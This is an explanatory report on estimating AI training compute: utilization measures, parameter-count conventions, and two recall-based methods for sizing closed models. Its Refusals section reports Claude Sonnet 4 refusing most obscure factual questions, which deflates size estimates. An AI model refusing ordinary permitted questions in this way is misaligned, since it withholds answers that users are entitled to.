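Pedersen and colleagues compared the two measures on 608 training jobs that an NVIDIA research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. The jobs came from 26 users and 80 configurations, and each used between 8 and 5,888 chips. The correlation was 0.53 across all the jobs and 0.78 after they excluded 82 for which the software had miscounted the FLOPs. Their abstract gives the 0.78 alongside the full count of 608 jobs, but it applies only to the remaining 526.

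The software and the counters gave almost identical averages over all 608 jobs, 25.1% and 25.0% respectively, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On a typical job, the two differed by 6.2 points. The software's average could therefore be roughly right for a group of jobs even if its figure for a particular model is badly wrong.

The later correlation, 0.98, comes from 174 jobs in one training run of a single model on 6,144 GB200s. Every job used the same FLOP formula, whereas the H100 jobs mixed many models. Pedersen and colleagues also averaged both measures over each job, which removed short-term noise; the moment-by-moment correlation was 0.72. A high correlation within one run shows that the counters follow changes in speed, but it would be just as high if the formula tripled every FLOP count, because multiplying a series by a constant doesn't change its correlations.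 The two measures also agreed to within one point on average, which is stronger evidence than the correlation.

MFU also rose in the same run when the engineers switched from a mixture of FP4, FP8 and BF16 to BF16 alone for debugging. Throughput per chip stayed roughly constant, but MFU is measured against the chip's rated speed, which is lower for BF16.

### The job that reported 54%

One of the miscounted H100 jobs trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters on 288 chips. Its software reported an MFU of 54.27%, which made it look like one of the most efficient jobs in the fleet, but the counters measured 25.58%.

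The model compressed each token's list of numbers from 2,048 to 512 before sending it to the experts, which made the experts' multiplications much smaller. NVIDIA's training software, Megatron-LM, counted the experts' operations as if they worked on all 2,048 numbers. The job's corrected MFU was 18.45%, slightly below the average in the fleet review.

The reported MFU of 54.27 is 2.1 times the 25.58 measured by the hardware counters and 2.9 times the corrected MFU of 18.45. The second ratio is the error in the FLOP count itself and the source of the paper's "~3×". It is also the relevant one for training compute, since an estimate based on the reported MFU would be almost three times too high.

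Pedersen and colleagues do not explain the remaining gap between 18.45% and 25.58%, a factor of 1.39. Repeating the whole forward pass would add a third to the chips' work, and padding would add another few percent, so together they could account for nearly all of the gap.

A similar error affected jobs that trained an 8-billion-parameter model with several types of layer. Megatron-LM counted every layer as an ordinary one and reported 24.51%, while the counters showed 15.56%. After the developers corrected the formula, the reported figures for later runs of a similar model were within about a percentage point of the counters' figures. These mistakes happened inside the company that makes both the chips and the software. Other developers who build unusual models could easily make them too, and an outsider who sees only the published percentage couldn't detect the error.

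### NVIDIA's fleet and the large AI companies

The AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's December 2026 post gives an average TFU of 17.2% for general language-model training and 30–40% for the best-tuned runs. The measurements cover 54.8 million GPU-hours, or 10,000 GPUs running for about seven and a half months. NVIDIA warns that the summary may be incomplete, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain, but the average is close to the 20% MFU in Pedersen and colleagues' review.

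A fleet average includes experiments that nobody has tuned. In one such experiment, a robotics team had left a debugging option on across 256 H100s, which made the chips wait for slow checks on ordinary processors. Utilization rose 2.5-fold when the team removed it. Job size alone does not explain low utilization. Among the 608 jobs, average MFU was 35.0% for those on 1,024 chips, 12.4% on 1,536, and 13.6% on 5,888.

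Suppliers quote higher ranges as normal. Lambda, which rents out GPUs, puts typical MFU for production-scale language-model training at 35–45%. This range may be fair for a company's main training run, but it is too high for a research cluster's work as a whole.

In 2026 The Information reported that xAI, which had around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs, had recently been running at a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of about 11%, according to a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. Nicolls, who wrote the memo, called the training performance "embarrassingly low", according to *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, a Business Insider article reposted by 1001rss. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that 11% was appalling, but that most of xAI's competitors had difficulty passing 40%.

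At its reported MFU of 11%, xAI got about as much work from 550,000 GPUs as a lab at 40% would get from 150,000. Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* equates the 11% with about 60,000 working GPUs. But MFU measures how much of the chips' rated speed goes into useful work, not how many chips are in use, so a lab at 40% could have every chip running all day.

Mujtaba gives utilization of up to 43% for Meta and up to 46% for Google, and benchmark.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja marnuje miliardy. Wąskie gardła hamują rozwój* gives 40–46% for companies such as these. Neither article specifies whether the numbers describe single runs or whole fleets. They seem to describe single runs, because Google published 46.2% for PaLM in 2022 and Meta published 38–43% for Llama 3 in 2024. If the articles' figures come from those papers, the articles are comparing xAI's recent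 average with single runs that its rivals chose to publish. Compared with NVIDIA's 17.2%, xAI's 11% is still poor, but much less of an outlier.

The 11% may also include idle chips. TechRadar's *Sell compute because we can’t compete* reports, citing internal documents, that xAI used less than half of Colossus's available capacity in 2025. If the 11% were an average over a cluster with half its chips idle, the running jobs would have been at 22%. A count of installed chips is therefore a poor basis for estimating how much compute went into any one model.

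### The GB300 record

NVIDIA reports a world record of 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU for training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 of its GB300 chips. It does not state the number format, which almost entirely determines the record's share of the chip's peak speed. NVIDIA rates the chip at 15,000 TFLOP/s in FP4. It notes elsewhere that the chip's 1.5-fold gain over the previous generation is in FP4, so the table uses the GB200's ratings for BF16 and FP8. The last column is for a larger run in November 2026, in which NVIDIA trained its own 2-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GB300s and reached 1,060 TFLOP/s per GPU.

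| Format | Dense rating (TFLOP/s) | Record, 256 GPUs | Larger run, 12,288 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2,500 | 66% | 42% |
| FP8 | 5,000 | 33% | 21% |
| FP4 | 15,000 | 11% | 7% |

The record probably did not use BF16 alone, since 66% would be close to what an H100 manages on bare matrix multiplications. Many runs mix formats, and for those Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak:

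effective peak = total FLOPs ÷ sum of (FLOPs in each format ÷ that format's peak)

If half the record's FLOPs were in FP8 and half in BF16, the effective peak would be 3,333 TFLOP/s and the utilization 49%. The throughput of 1,648 TFLOP/s is therefore more informative than any percentage derived from it.

A chip's rating is a poor predictor of its throughput. The GB300 record is 2.7 times NVIDIA's earlier result for the same model on the GB200, which was 606 TFLOP/s per GPU, although the two chips have the same BF16 and FP8 ratings. Software accounts for much of the increase. NVIDIA says that software improvements made the GB300 system 1.5 times as fast in six months. It also says that runs using JAX, a different software framework, became nearly ten times as fast over a similar period, though they still reached only 1,025 TFLOP/s.

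These announcements also report scaling efficiency, which compares the speed per chip of a large cluster with that of a smaller one. The DeepSeek-V3 run kept 98.5% of its speed per chip going from 256 to 1,024 chips, and the 2-trillion-parameter run kept 98.2% going from 4,096 to 12,288. These percentages don't measure utilization, since a cluster running at 5% of its rated speed could have the same scaling efficiency. The length of the training texts affects speed per chip more than cluster size does. On 512 chips, NVIDIA's 2-trillion-parameter model ran at 1,258 TFLOP/s per GPU with texts of 8,000 tokens and at 883 with texts of a million.

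### "Percent busy" is a different measure

Cast AI, which sells software for managing cloud computing, analyzed tens of thousands of clusters that companies rent from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and found an average GPU utilization of only 5%. This is unlikely to be a share of peak FLOP/s. Cast AI does not name the counter it used, but it describes one cluster whose "GPU utilization" rose to 200–300% after several programs began sharing each chip, and a share of peak cannot exceed 100%.

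The cloud company CoreWeave explains that the GPU utilization shown on a monitoring screen is the fraction of time that at least one program is running on the chip. An H100 generating text for a single user could therefore show 100% utilization while delivering about 0.3% of its rated speed.

These low figures mostly mean that chips are waiting for work. The clusters Cast AI measured often run finished models, which receive requests in bursts. Cast AI's president also blames companies for keeping chips they fear they could not get back. The sample may overrepresent wasteful companies, because Cast AI measured organizations that later switched on its automation. Its 5% and NVIDIA's 17.2% therefore measure different things in different populations, and the difference between them does not show how well either group trains models.

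### Who supplies the figures

Nearly all these records come from organizations with a stake in the result. NVIDIA sells the chips whose record it announces, and Cast AI sells a remedy for the waste it measures. xAI's 11% figure was leaked, so the company may have had less reason to inflate it, but nobody outside can check how xAI calculated it. Some outsiders run their own tests. Patel and Nishball (2025), for example, benchmarked groups of 128 to 2,048 H100s. Such tests can show what a well-configured cluster achieves on a chosen model, but not how a company's own cluster performed in a given month.

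According to benchmark.pl, some researchers also inflate their utilization because managers are less likely to take chips away from a team that looks busy. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a summary of The Information's reporting, reports that some teams do this by rerunning tests they have already finished.

Reading counters on the chip would not expose this. The tensor cores do the arithmetic in a repeated test, so TFU rises along with MFU and percent busy, although no model gets any better. Strict management could make the problem worse by giving teams with idle chips a strong reason to find something to run on them. TechRadar reports that Musk threatened to dismiss anyone wasting GPUs and began asking selected engineers for weekly accounts of what they used them for.

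## Parameter counts: published models and estimates for closed ones

The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens. This avoids the uncertainty about chips and utilization, but it requires a correct parameter count. When a developer publishes a model's files, anyone can count the parameters exactly, although the number in the model's name may differ considerably from the true count. Developers of closed models, which outsiders can use only through a website or a programming interface, rarely disclose a count. Two methods from 2026 estimate it from a model's answers, but for several closed models the two estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

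### Names and counts in open models

| Model | Number in the name | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 × 7 = 56 billion | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | none | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4 billion | about 8 billion | 4 billion "effective" |

Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, has eight experts in each layer. Across all layers, the eight sets of experts have 5.6 billion parameters each, or 45.1 billion altogether. They share another 1.6 billion for attention and vocabulary, which brings the total to 46.7 billion. Each token uses two experts per layer and the shared parameters, so 12.9 billion parameters are active.

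OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 3% fewer parameters than the 120 billion in its name, which hardly matters. But only 5.1 billion of them are active for each token, and the name doesn't include that figure. In the three mixture-of-experts models here, the total count is between 3.6 and 23 times the active count, so comparing one model's total with another's active count can cause a far larger error than rounding does.

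Google designed Gemma 3n for phones and named its two versions, E4B and E2B, by their "effective" parameter counts. E4B has about 8 billion parameters, but a large share of them are in lookup tables that a phone can keep outside its fastest memory, so it needs about as much of that memory as an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model. The smaller E2B has about 5 billion parameters in total.

Even a parameter count taken from a model's published files can include parts that the main model doesn't need. DeepSeek-V3's files contain 685 billion parameters, but 14 billion of these belong to a module for predicting an extra token ahead, which the main model can run without.

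Compressed files cause larger errors. Most of gpt-oss-120b's parameters are 4-bit numbers, and its files pack two of them into each byte. A hosting site that counts each stored entry as one parameter would count about 57 billion bytes of packed expert parameters, 3.6 billion scaling factors and 2.1 billion ordinary parameters, for a total of 63 billion, little more than half the true count. Some other formats pack eight 4-bit numbers into one 32-bit integer, so the same method would count only an eighth of the packed parameters. To correct these errors, the site has to account for the format of each file.

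### Embeddings and two conflicting scaling laws

Researchers also disagree about whether to count embedding parameters. An embedding table stores a list of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary, which the model looks up whenever that token appears. In small models these tables can make up much of the total. Google's Gemma 3 270M has about 170 million embedding parameters and 100 million others, so its parameter count is about 2.7 times as high with embeddings as without them.

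This choice contributed to a well-known conflict. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model, with the best parameter count growing as compute to the power 0.73. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study put the exponent at about 0.5. A developer with a hundred times the compute would use 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text under Kaplan's rule, but 10 times as much of each under Chinchilla's.

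Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters out of their counts, whereas the Chinchilla study included them. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) found that this omission, combined with the small size of Kaplan's models, biased Kaplan's scaling exponent.

A simplified calculation shows how the bias arises. An embedding table grows in proportion to the model's width. The rest of the model grows roughly with the cube of the width, if the number of layers rises in step. So if *n* is the parameter count without embeddings, the embeddings grow as *n*^(1/3). Suppose Chinchilla is right that total parameters and training tokens should grow together:

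- In a very small model, nearly all the parameters are embeddings, so the total and the number of tokens both grow as *n*^(1/3). Kaplan's measure of compute, 6 × *n* × tokens, then grows as *n*^(4/3), and *n* grows as compute^(3/4).
- In a very large model, embeddings are negligible. Tokens grow as *n*, compute grows as *n*², and *n* grows as compute^(1/2).

Someone who studied small models and left embeddings out of the parameter count would therefore find an exponent between 0.5 and 0.75 even if the Chinchilla rule held exactly. Kaplan's 0.73 is near the top of that range. Pearce and Song don't attribute the whole discrepancy to counting, because the studies also used different text, tokenizers and training schedules.

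Whether a parameter count includes embeddings matters less for larger models. Embeddings make up 31% of the 124 million parameters in the smallest version of GPT-2, but only about 0.4% of GPT-3's 175 billion. The choice still affects scaling-law predictions, because researchers fit the laws on small models and extrapolate to large ones.

Researchers have no agreed convention on whether parameter counts should include embeddings. Pearce and Song see no reason to exclude them if they capture something about language. *Predictable Scale* (2025) compared scaling laws fitted with and without embeddings and found that they agreed near the models used for fitting, but that the version without embeddings extrapolated better. Anyone combining older results has to convert between the two counts, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) does for scaling laws on images and video.

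### Estimating size from obscure facts

The weights of closed models aren't public, so their parameters can't be counted directly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates their size from how many questions about obscure facts they answer correctly. Li posted the paper in April 2026 and later revised it substantially.

A model can compute the answer to an arithmetic problem, but to state that the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded in 1810, it must have stored the date. If the plausible founding years span 500 years, storing the exact year takes about 9 bits. Earlier experiments found that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so storing a given number of facts requires some minimum number of parameters.

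That minimum is not useful by itself, because at 9 bits per answer, a model could store the answers to all 1,311 questions in Li's cleaned set in about 6,000 parameters. The questions are useful as a sample of everything else the model knows, and Li estimates model sizes from a line fitted to open models of known size.

He wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, 200 in each. Most of the easy ones came from GPT-5. For the harder ones he used Wikidata, a public database of facts, and records of computer scientists, because a language model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned. He sorted the questions into tiers using six models of increasing size. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model answered it correctly and the third did not. None of the six models correctly answered the questions in the seventh tier. An automated check later flagged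 89 questions as ambiguous or wrong, leaving 1,311.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded the answers. The score is the average share correct across the seven tiers, with half credit for some partial answers about researchers. Li fitted this line to 93 open models:

score = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.242

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.826 and dividing by 0.159 gives 3.67, and 10 to that power is about 4,700, so the estimate is 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion. Because a tenfold increase in size adds only 16 percentage points to the score, one extra point raises the estimated size by 16%, and 8 extra points more than triple it.

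To test the line, Li left out each open model in turn, refitted the line to the other 92 and predicted the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. His predictions were within a factor of two of the true size for 72% of models and within a factor of three for 86%. His 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 either side of the estimate, so for GPT-5.5 it runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

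The line explains 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910), but this is less impressive than it sounds because the models range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, a factor of about 12,000. Almost any measure of knowledge would separate the two ends of that range. R² is 0.67 among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, which are mostly large, and leading closed models are probably of this kind. Li also excluded some open models before fitting because they refused too many questions or had lost ability in later training. An outsider can count a closed model's refusals, but can't easily tell whether it scores low because it is small or because it is a large model that lost knowledge.

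His size data have the naming problems described above. He lists Gemma 3n E4B at 4 billion parameters, which makes the prediction of about 5 billion look slightly too high, when it is too low compared with the model's full 8 billion. He also wrongly classes gpt-oss-120b as a dense model. Neither mistake would move a line fitted to 93 points very far.

### Total parameters predict recall better than active ones

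For the mixture-of-experts models, R² is 0.67 when Li uses total parameters and 0.41 when he uses active ones. This makes sense if the facts are spread across the experts. A question about a Norwegian bridge may activate different experts from one about a film director, so over a thousand questions the model draws on far more of its parameters than it uses for any one token.

Total parameters may have a smaller advantage over active parameters than those two numbers suggest. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, point out that most of the open models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and that such a narrow range by itself lowers R². In the first version of the paper, total parameters still gave somewhat better predictions, with a median error of 1.49-fold compared with 1.69-fold for active parameters.

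This makes training compute harder to estimate, because the factor-of-six rule requires the number of active parameters. Suppose GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters in total. About 200 billion would be active if it activates the same share as gpt-oss-120b, and 1.3 trillion if it activates the same share as Mixtral 8x7B. Even a perfect estimate of the total would therefore leave the compute uncertain by a factor of six, without counting uncertainty about how much text OpenAI used.

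### Refusals

Li scores both refusals and wrong answers as zero, so the method underestimates the size of a model that refuses questions it could have answered correctly.

Anthropic's Claude models show how large this effect can be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, which corresponds to about 1.1 trillion parameters on Li's line. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, which corresponds to about 49 billion. Anthropic probably didn't make the new model 22 times smaller. Sonnet 4 refused 85% of fifth-tier questions, while 3.7 Sonnet refused only 15%. Some of the refused facts may really be missing from Sonnet 4, and Li concedes that he can't measure how many.

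Estimates for the larger Claude Opus models also fall, from about 1.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li again attributes the decline to refusals and treats the later estimates as lower bounds. Refusals do lower the estimates, but other features of training can raise them, so the later figures are not reliable lower bounds. Among the open models, the estimate for DeepSeek V4 Flash was 5.4 times too large.

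The same model can also get very different estimates depending on whether its reasoning mode is on. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. The line gives a decent estimate of 2.2 trillion with reasoning on, but only 181 billion with it off, a twelvefold difference. Most models shift much less. Across 30 pairs, reasoning raised the score by 2.3 points on average, which corresponds to an increase of about 40% in estimated size.

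### How scoring rules moved the estimates

The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters, and the claim spread widely on Twitter. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis and got about 1.5 trillion. Li then revised the paper's estimate to 4.7 trillion.

The original scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Small models guess often on hard questions, so their scores in the upper tiers would have fallen below zero. According to the paper, these negative scores counted in full, but the code raised them to zero. This made small models look better and flattened the fitted line. On a flatter line, a given gain in score corresponds to a larger gain in size, so the size estimates for the best models rose.

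Sturb and LawrenceC removed this floor and 131 questions (9.4% of the set) that they judged ambiguous or wrong. Many of these questions were about researchers who share a name with someone else in the database. Their corrections lowered R² from 0.917 to 0.815 and widened the prediction interval from 3.0-fold to 5.7-fold. They took the change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices, and didn't offer 1.5 trillion as a better estimate of GPT-5.5's size.

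Li accepted the criticism. He replied that he and his coding agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models" for now. His revision drops the penalty, so scores can no longer be negative and the floor has no effect.

A table in Li's paper also shows how much his estimates depend on the scoring rules. With the same answers, the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranges from 972 billion to 4.9 trillion parameters, depending on the floor and the penalty for wrong answers. A penalty favours models that refuse to answer over models that guess. With the floor unchanged, raising the penalty from zero to two points per wrong answer increases the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion and reduces the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses, from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion.

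The fit to open models can't show which rule is right. A small penalty with the floor gives a slightly better R² than no penalty, 0.936 against 0.910. Li prefers no penalty because it leaves fewer settings to adjust to get a desired answer. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't make the 4.7 trillion estimate more likely to be correct.

### Recall of famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size by having it predict the next word in fragments of famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland* or the US Constitution, rather than answer questions. Larger models get more of these words right because they have memorized more of the text.

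Nikolić tests each model on 37 famous texts, using fragments of six lengths from 4 to 24 tokens. For each combination of text and length, Nikolić samples 100 places in the text and asks for the next word with five differently worded prompts. The model gets credit if any of the five answers is correct. Four obscure recent works provide a baseline for how well the model guesses words it hasn't memorized. Testing one model takes 123,000 prompts and produces 444 accuracy figures, half raw and half with the baseline subtracted.

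A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then reduces the 444 figures to one. It finds the weighted combination along which the models differ most. Nothing in the technique guarantees that this combination reflects size. If the models had differed mainly in how long their developers trained them, it would have picked up training time instead. On 19 open dense models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, it did track size closely:

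parameters in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62 × *z*)

Here *z* is the model's position on the combined scale. R² is 0.95, and when Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two. Li's predictions were that close for only 72% of his models, though his set was much larger and more varied. Some of Nikolić's 19 models are also closely related. The two largest, Hermes 3 and Hermes 4, are retrained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so when one is left out, the fit still includes another 405-billion-parameter model with the same base.

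Hermes 3 and Hermes 4 also show a weakness in estimating size from question answering. Both have 405 billion parameters, but Li's line gives 22 billion for Hermes 3 and 58 billion for Hermes 4. Nikolić's method, in its own test, placed both within a factor of two of the correct size. Retraining apparently changed how the models answer obscure questions much more than how they continue familiar text.

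Nikolić also has a test for which of two models is larger. It averages the difference in the models' accuracy on each of 37 texts, then randomly flips the signs of these averages many times. If fewer than 5% of the random versions add up to a lead as large as the real one, the test classifies the leading model as larger. Among the dense models, about 91% of these classifications were correct, and the test found 87% of the pairs in which one model was larger.

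For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić claims only a lower bound, which is either half the size given by the formula or the size of the largest dense model that the target beats, whichever is higher. The second figure cannot exceed 405 billion parameters, because there was no larger dense model to compare with.

Nikolić reports that the bound held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models, but one of these results depends on a parameter count taken from the model's name. The list gives WizardLM-2 8x22B 176 billion parameters, which is 8 × 22 billion. Microsoft built that model on Mixtral 8x22B, which Li lists at 141 billion. The total is lower than 176 billion because the experts share part of the model, as in the smaller Mixtral. Nikolić's lower bound of 151 billion is therefore too high, and the method succeeded on 15 of the 16 models.

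The bounds are often very loose. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters, but its lower bound is 111 billion. The formula's unhalved estimates were too high for WizardLM-2 by a factor of 2.1 and too low for the other 15 models by factors of 1.5 to 5, so no single correction would make them good estimates.

### Price and serving speed

Before these methods, outsiders mostly estimated size from what a company charges and how fast its model writes. Because memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip writes text for one user, an observed speed puts a ceiling on the number of active parameters:

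active parameters ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (tokens per second × bytes per parameter)

Eight H100s can together read about 26.8 trillion bytes per second. If a model on those chips writes 100 tokens per second, it can read at most 268 billion bytes per token. That allows up to 134 billion active parameters at 2 bytes each, or 536 billion at half a byte each. An outsider usually doesn't know the number format, the number of chips or even the type of chip. Some companies also have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check at once. This produces more than one token per reading, so the large model can have more active parameters than the calculation allows.

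Prices add further unknowns, such as the company's profit margin and how many users it serves together. Li puts the uncertainty of these estimates at a factor of two or more. A factor of two would be narrower than his own interval, but that interval comes from tests on models of known size, while the factor of two is closer to a judgment about the assumptions. The approach is most informative about active parameters, because they determine the work per token. Li suggests combining it with factual recall, but this would help only with an assumption about how the active count relates to the count estimated from recall.

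Estimates of GPT-4o's size are fairly close. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated about 200 billion total parameters from serving costs and speeds. GPT-4o's score of 65.4% on Li's questions corresponds to 390 billion, and Nikolić's formula gives 139 billion. The first version of Li's paper gave 720 billion.

### The same closed models under both recall methods

Agreement is much worse for other models. The table uses non-reasoning versions. Where Li doesn't print an estimate, the table gives the one implied by his published score and line. Nikolić's formula treats each model as dense, so its estimate is probably too low for a mixture-of-experts model.

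| Model | Li: estimate (90% interval) | Nikolić: formula | Nikolić: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3T (390B–4.0T) | 866B | 433B |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 770B (240B–2.5T) | 563B | 405B |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49B (15B–160B) | 572B | 405B |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 240B (76B–770B) | 144B | 104B |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1T (330B–3.4T) | 163B | 111B |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2T (680B–6.9T) | 122B | 111B |
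| GPT-4.1 mini | 500B (160B–1.6T) | 21B | 12B |

The two methods give incompatible estimates for Claude Sonnet 4, since the top of Li's interval is well below Nikolić's lower bound. Refusals easily explain the gap, and Nikolić's figure is more believable.

OpenAI's models are harder to explain. For GPT-4.1 mini, the estimates differ by a factor of 24. Treating it as a mixture of experts narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The largest underestimate among the open models was fivefold, and a correction of that size would raise the lower estimate from 21 billion to about 105 billion, still below Li's interval. GPT-4.1 and its mini version guess on nearly every question they can't answer, and Li's scoring gives them credit for lucky guesses. Nikolić warns that training a model not to reproduce books, perhaps for copyright reasons, would make it look too small. OpenAI may have done this, but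 there is no direct evidence of it here.

The methods disagree even about which model is larger. Li's line makes GPT-4.1 about 45 times as large as Claude Sonnet 4, while Nikolić's formula makes Sonnet 4 nearly five times as large as GPT-4.1. Nikolić infers from the OpenAI results that the company stopped adding parameters and improved its models in other ways, but the evidence for this is weak because the methods disagree so strongly.

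### Whether open models are a fair guide to closed ones

Both methods assume that a closed model stores as much factual knowledge per parameter as an open one. The best evidence for this is that factual recall at a given size barely changed among open models released between 2023 and 2026. Sturb and LawrenceC confirmed this result under every variation they tried. Three years of new training methods from 19 developers made little difference on average, so closed developers' models may not be very different either.

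But averages hide large differences between developers. On Li's line, GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comes out at three times its true size, and Cohere's Command R+ at a quarter. Removing one model at a time is also an easier test than estimating the size of a closed model, because other models from the same developer stay in the data. Holding out every model from one developer at once would be more realistic.

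Training text is a likely cause of these differences. Li found that models mainly know facts about institutions and places that people often write about. For 78 of his questions, the share of models that answered correctly correlated at 0.77 with views of the subject's Wikipedia page. A company that bought access to archives, or repeated rare documents more often during training, could get a higher score from a model of the same size, making it look larger than it is. New models could also look smaller than they are if developers spend less effort on obscure facts, as one commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's post expects.

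Nikolić tries to remove this problem by using texts that every developer is sure to have. As evidence of equal exposure, Nikolić shows that models largely agree on which of the 37 texts are easiest to predict, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. This agreement doesn't fully establish equal exposure, because if one company had trained on every book twice as often as another, its model might predict all of them better and still rank them in the same order.

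Li lists no size for DeepSeek V3.1 or MiMo-V2-Pro, so they provide an accidental test of his line. Nikolić gives them 670 billion and 1 trillion parameters, but their scores on Li's questions correspond to about 150 billion and 300 billion. Both true sizes are above Li's 90% interval, though the second only just. The error for V3.1 is especially awkward because its predecessor, V3, has the same architecture and was estimated at 642 billion, almost exactly right. Two models are too few to replace the tests on the other 93, but estimating their sizes is more like estimating the size of a closed model.

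There is almost nothing to check estimates for truly closed models against. Elon Musk told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. That implies 3 trillion for Grok 4, but *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gives it 1.7 trillion. Li's estimate is 2.0 trillion, with an interval from 619 billion to 6.3 trillion, which includes both figures and so doesn't help decide between them. He also lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion, a widely repeated number that OpenAI has never confirmed. GPT-4's score corresponds to about 620 billion, with an interval that also includes the rumoured figure.

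The line is weakest for the largest closed models. Li had only two sizes of open model at a trillion parameters or more, so his estimates for GPT-5.5 and its rivals extend the line beyond most of the data. A newer open model could improve this. *Она точно лучше Grok 4.5 и может обойти Kimi* (2026), a Russian-language news article, reported in July that Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, which the company called the world's largest open model, and cited a researcher's figure of 2.8 trillion parameters. Before adding K3 to the calibration, anyone with the question set could estimate its size from its answers and compare the estimate with a count from the published files.

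## Training compute: what developers state and what outsiders estimate

Few developers of closed models publish their training compute, so most quoted figures are outside estimates. In December 2026 Anthropic announced that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. One outsider had guessed 3 × 10^26 for its Opus 4 models, which is more than three times the true figure for any of them that took less than 10^26. Estimates for open models can be much more accurate. For example, DeepSeek's report on its V3 model gives enough detail to calculate the training compute to within about a third.

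### Two methods and their errors

An outsider can count operations with the factor-of-six rule, or start from the hardware and how long it ran.

The factor of six is the smallest problem with counting operations. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) puts the range for language models at 5 to 8 and uses 6. Mistaking total for active parameters is a much larger error, and would overstate DeepSeek-V3's compute 18-fold. The token count also has to include repeats, so a model that goes through the same 5 trillion tokens three times has trained on 15 trillion. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their parameter or token counts.

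The hardware method requires the number of chips, the running time, the peak rating and the utilization, and outsiders usually know one or two of these. News reports may give the size of a cluster, but a company seldom devotes all of it to one model. Utilization is even harder to determine. Reported figures for large AI companies range from 11% for xAI to 46% for Google, so a wrong guess could by itself put an estimate off by a factor of four.

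These errors multiply. Suppose an outsider misjudges the number of chips, the running time and the utilization by a factor of 1.5 each. If all three errors are in the same direction, the estimate is off by a factor of 3.4. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error is about a factor of two.

Wang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence of how accurate such estimates are. They estimated the carbon emissions from training thousands of open models, mostly from FLOP counts, and compared the results with developers' own figures for 292 of them. After they removed the most extreme errors, 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two and 82% within a factor of three. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, they estimated 1,010 tonnes, while the disclosed figure was 1,900. Emissions also depend on the chips' power use and the local electricity supply, so the comparison doesn't isolate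 errors in the FLOP counts. The paper also contains a mistake common in the hardware method. It lists the A100's speed as 312 TFLOP/s in the TF32 format, but that is the chip's dense BF16 rating, and its dense TF32 rating is half that.

### DeepSeek-V3 both ways

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has the inputs for both methods. The model activates 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

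6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs

Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same matrix ratings. At the dense BF16 rating of 989 TFLOP/s, those hours would have produced:

2.664 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOPs

If both inputs are right, each chip averaged about 343 TFLOP/s, or 35% of its BF16 rating.

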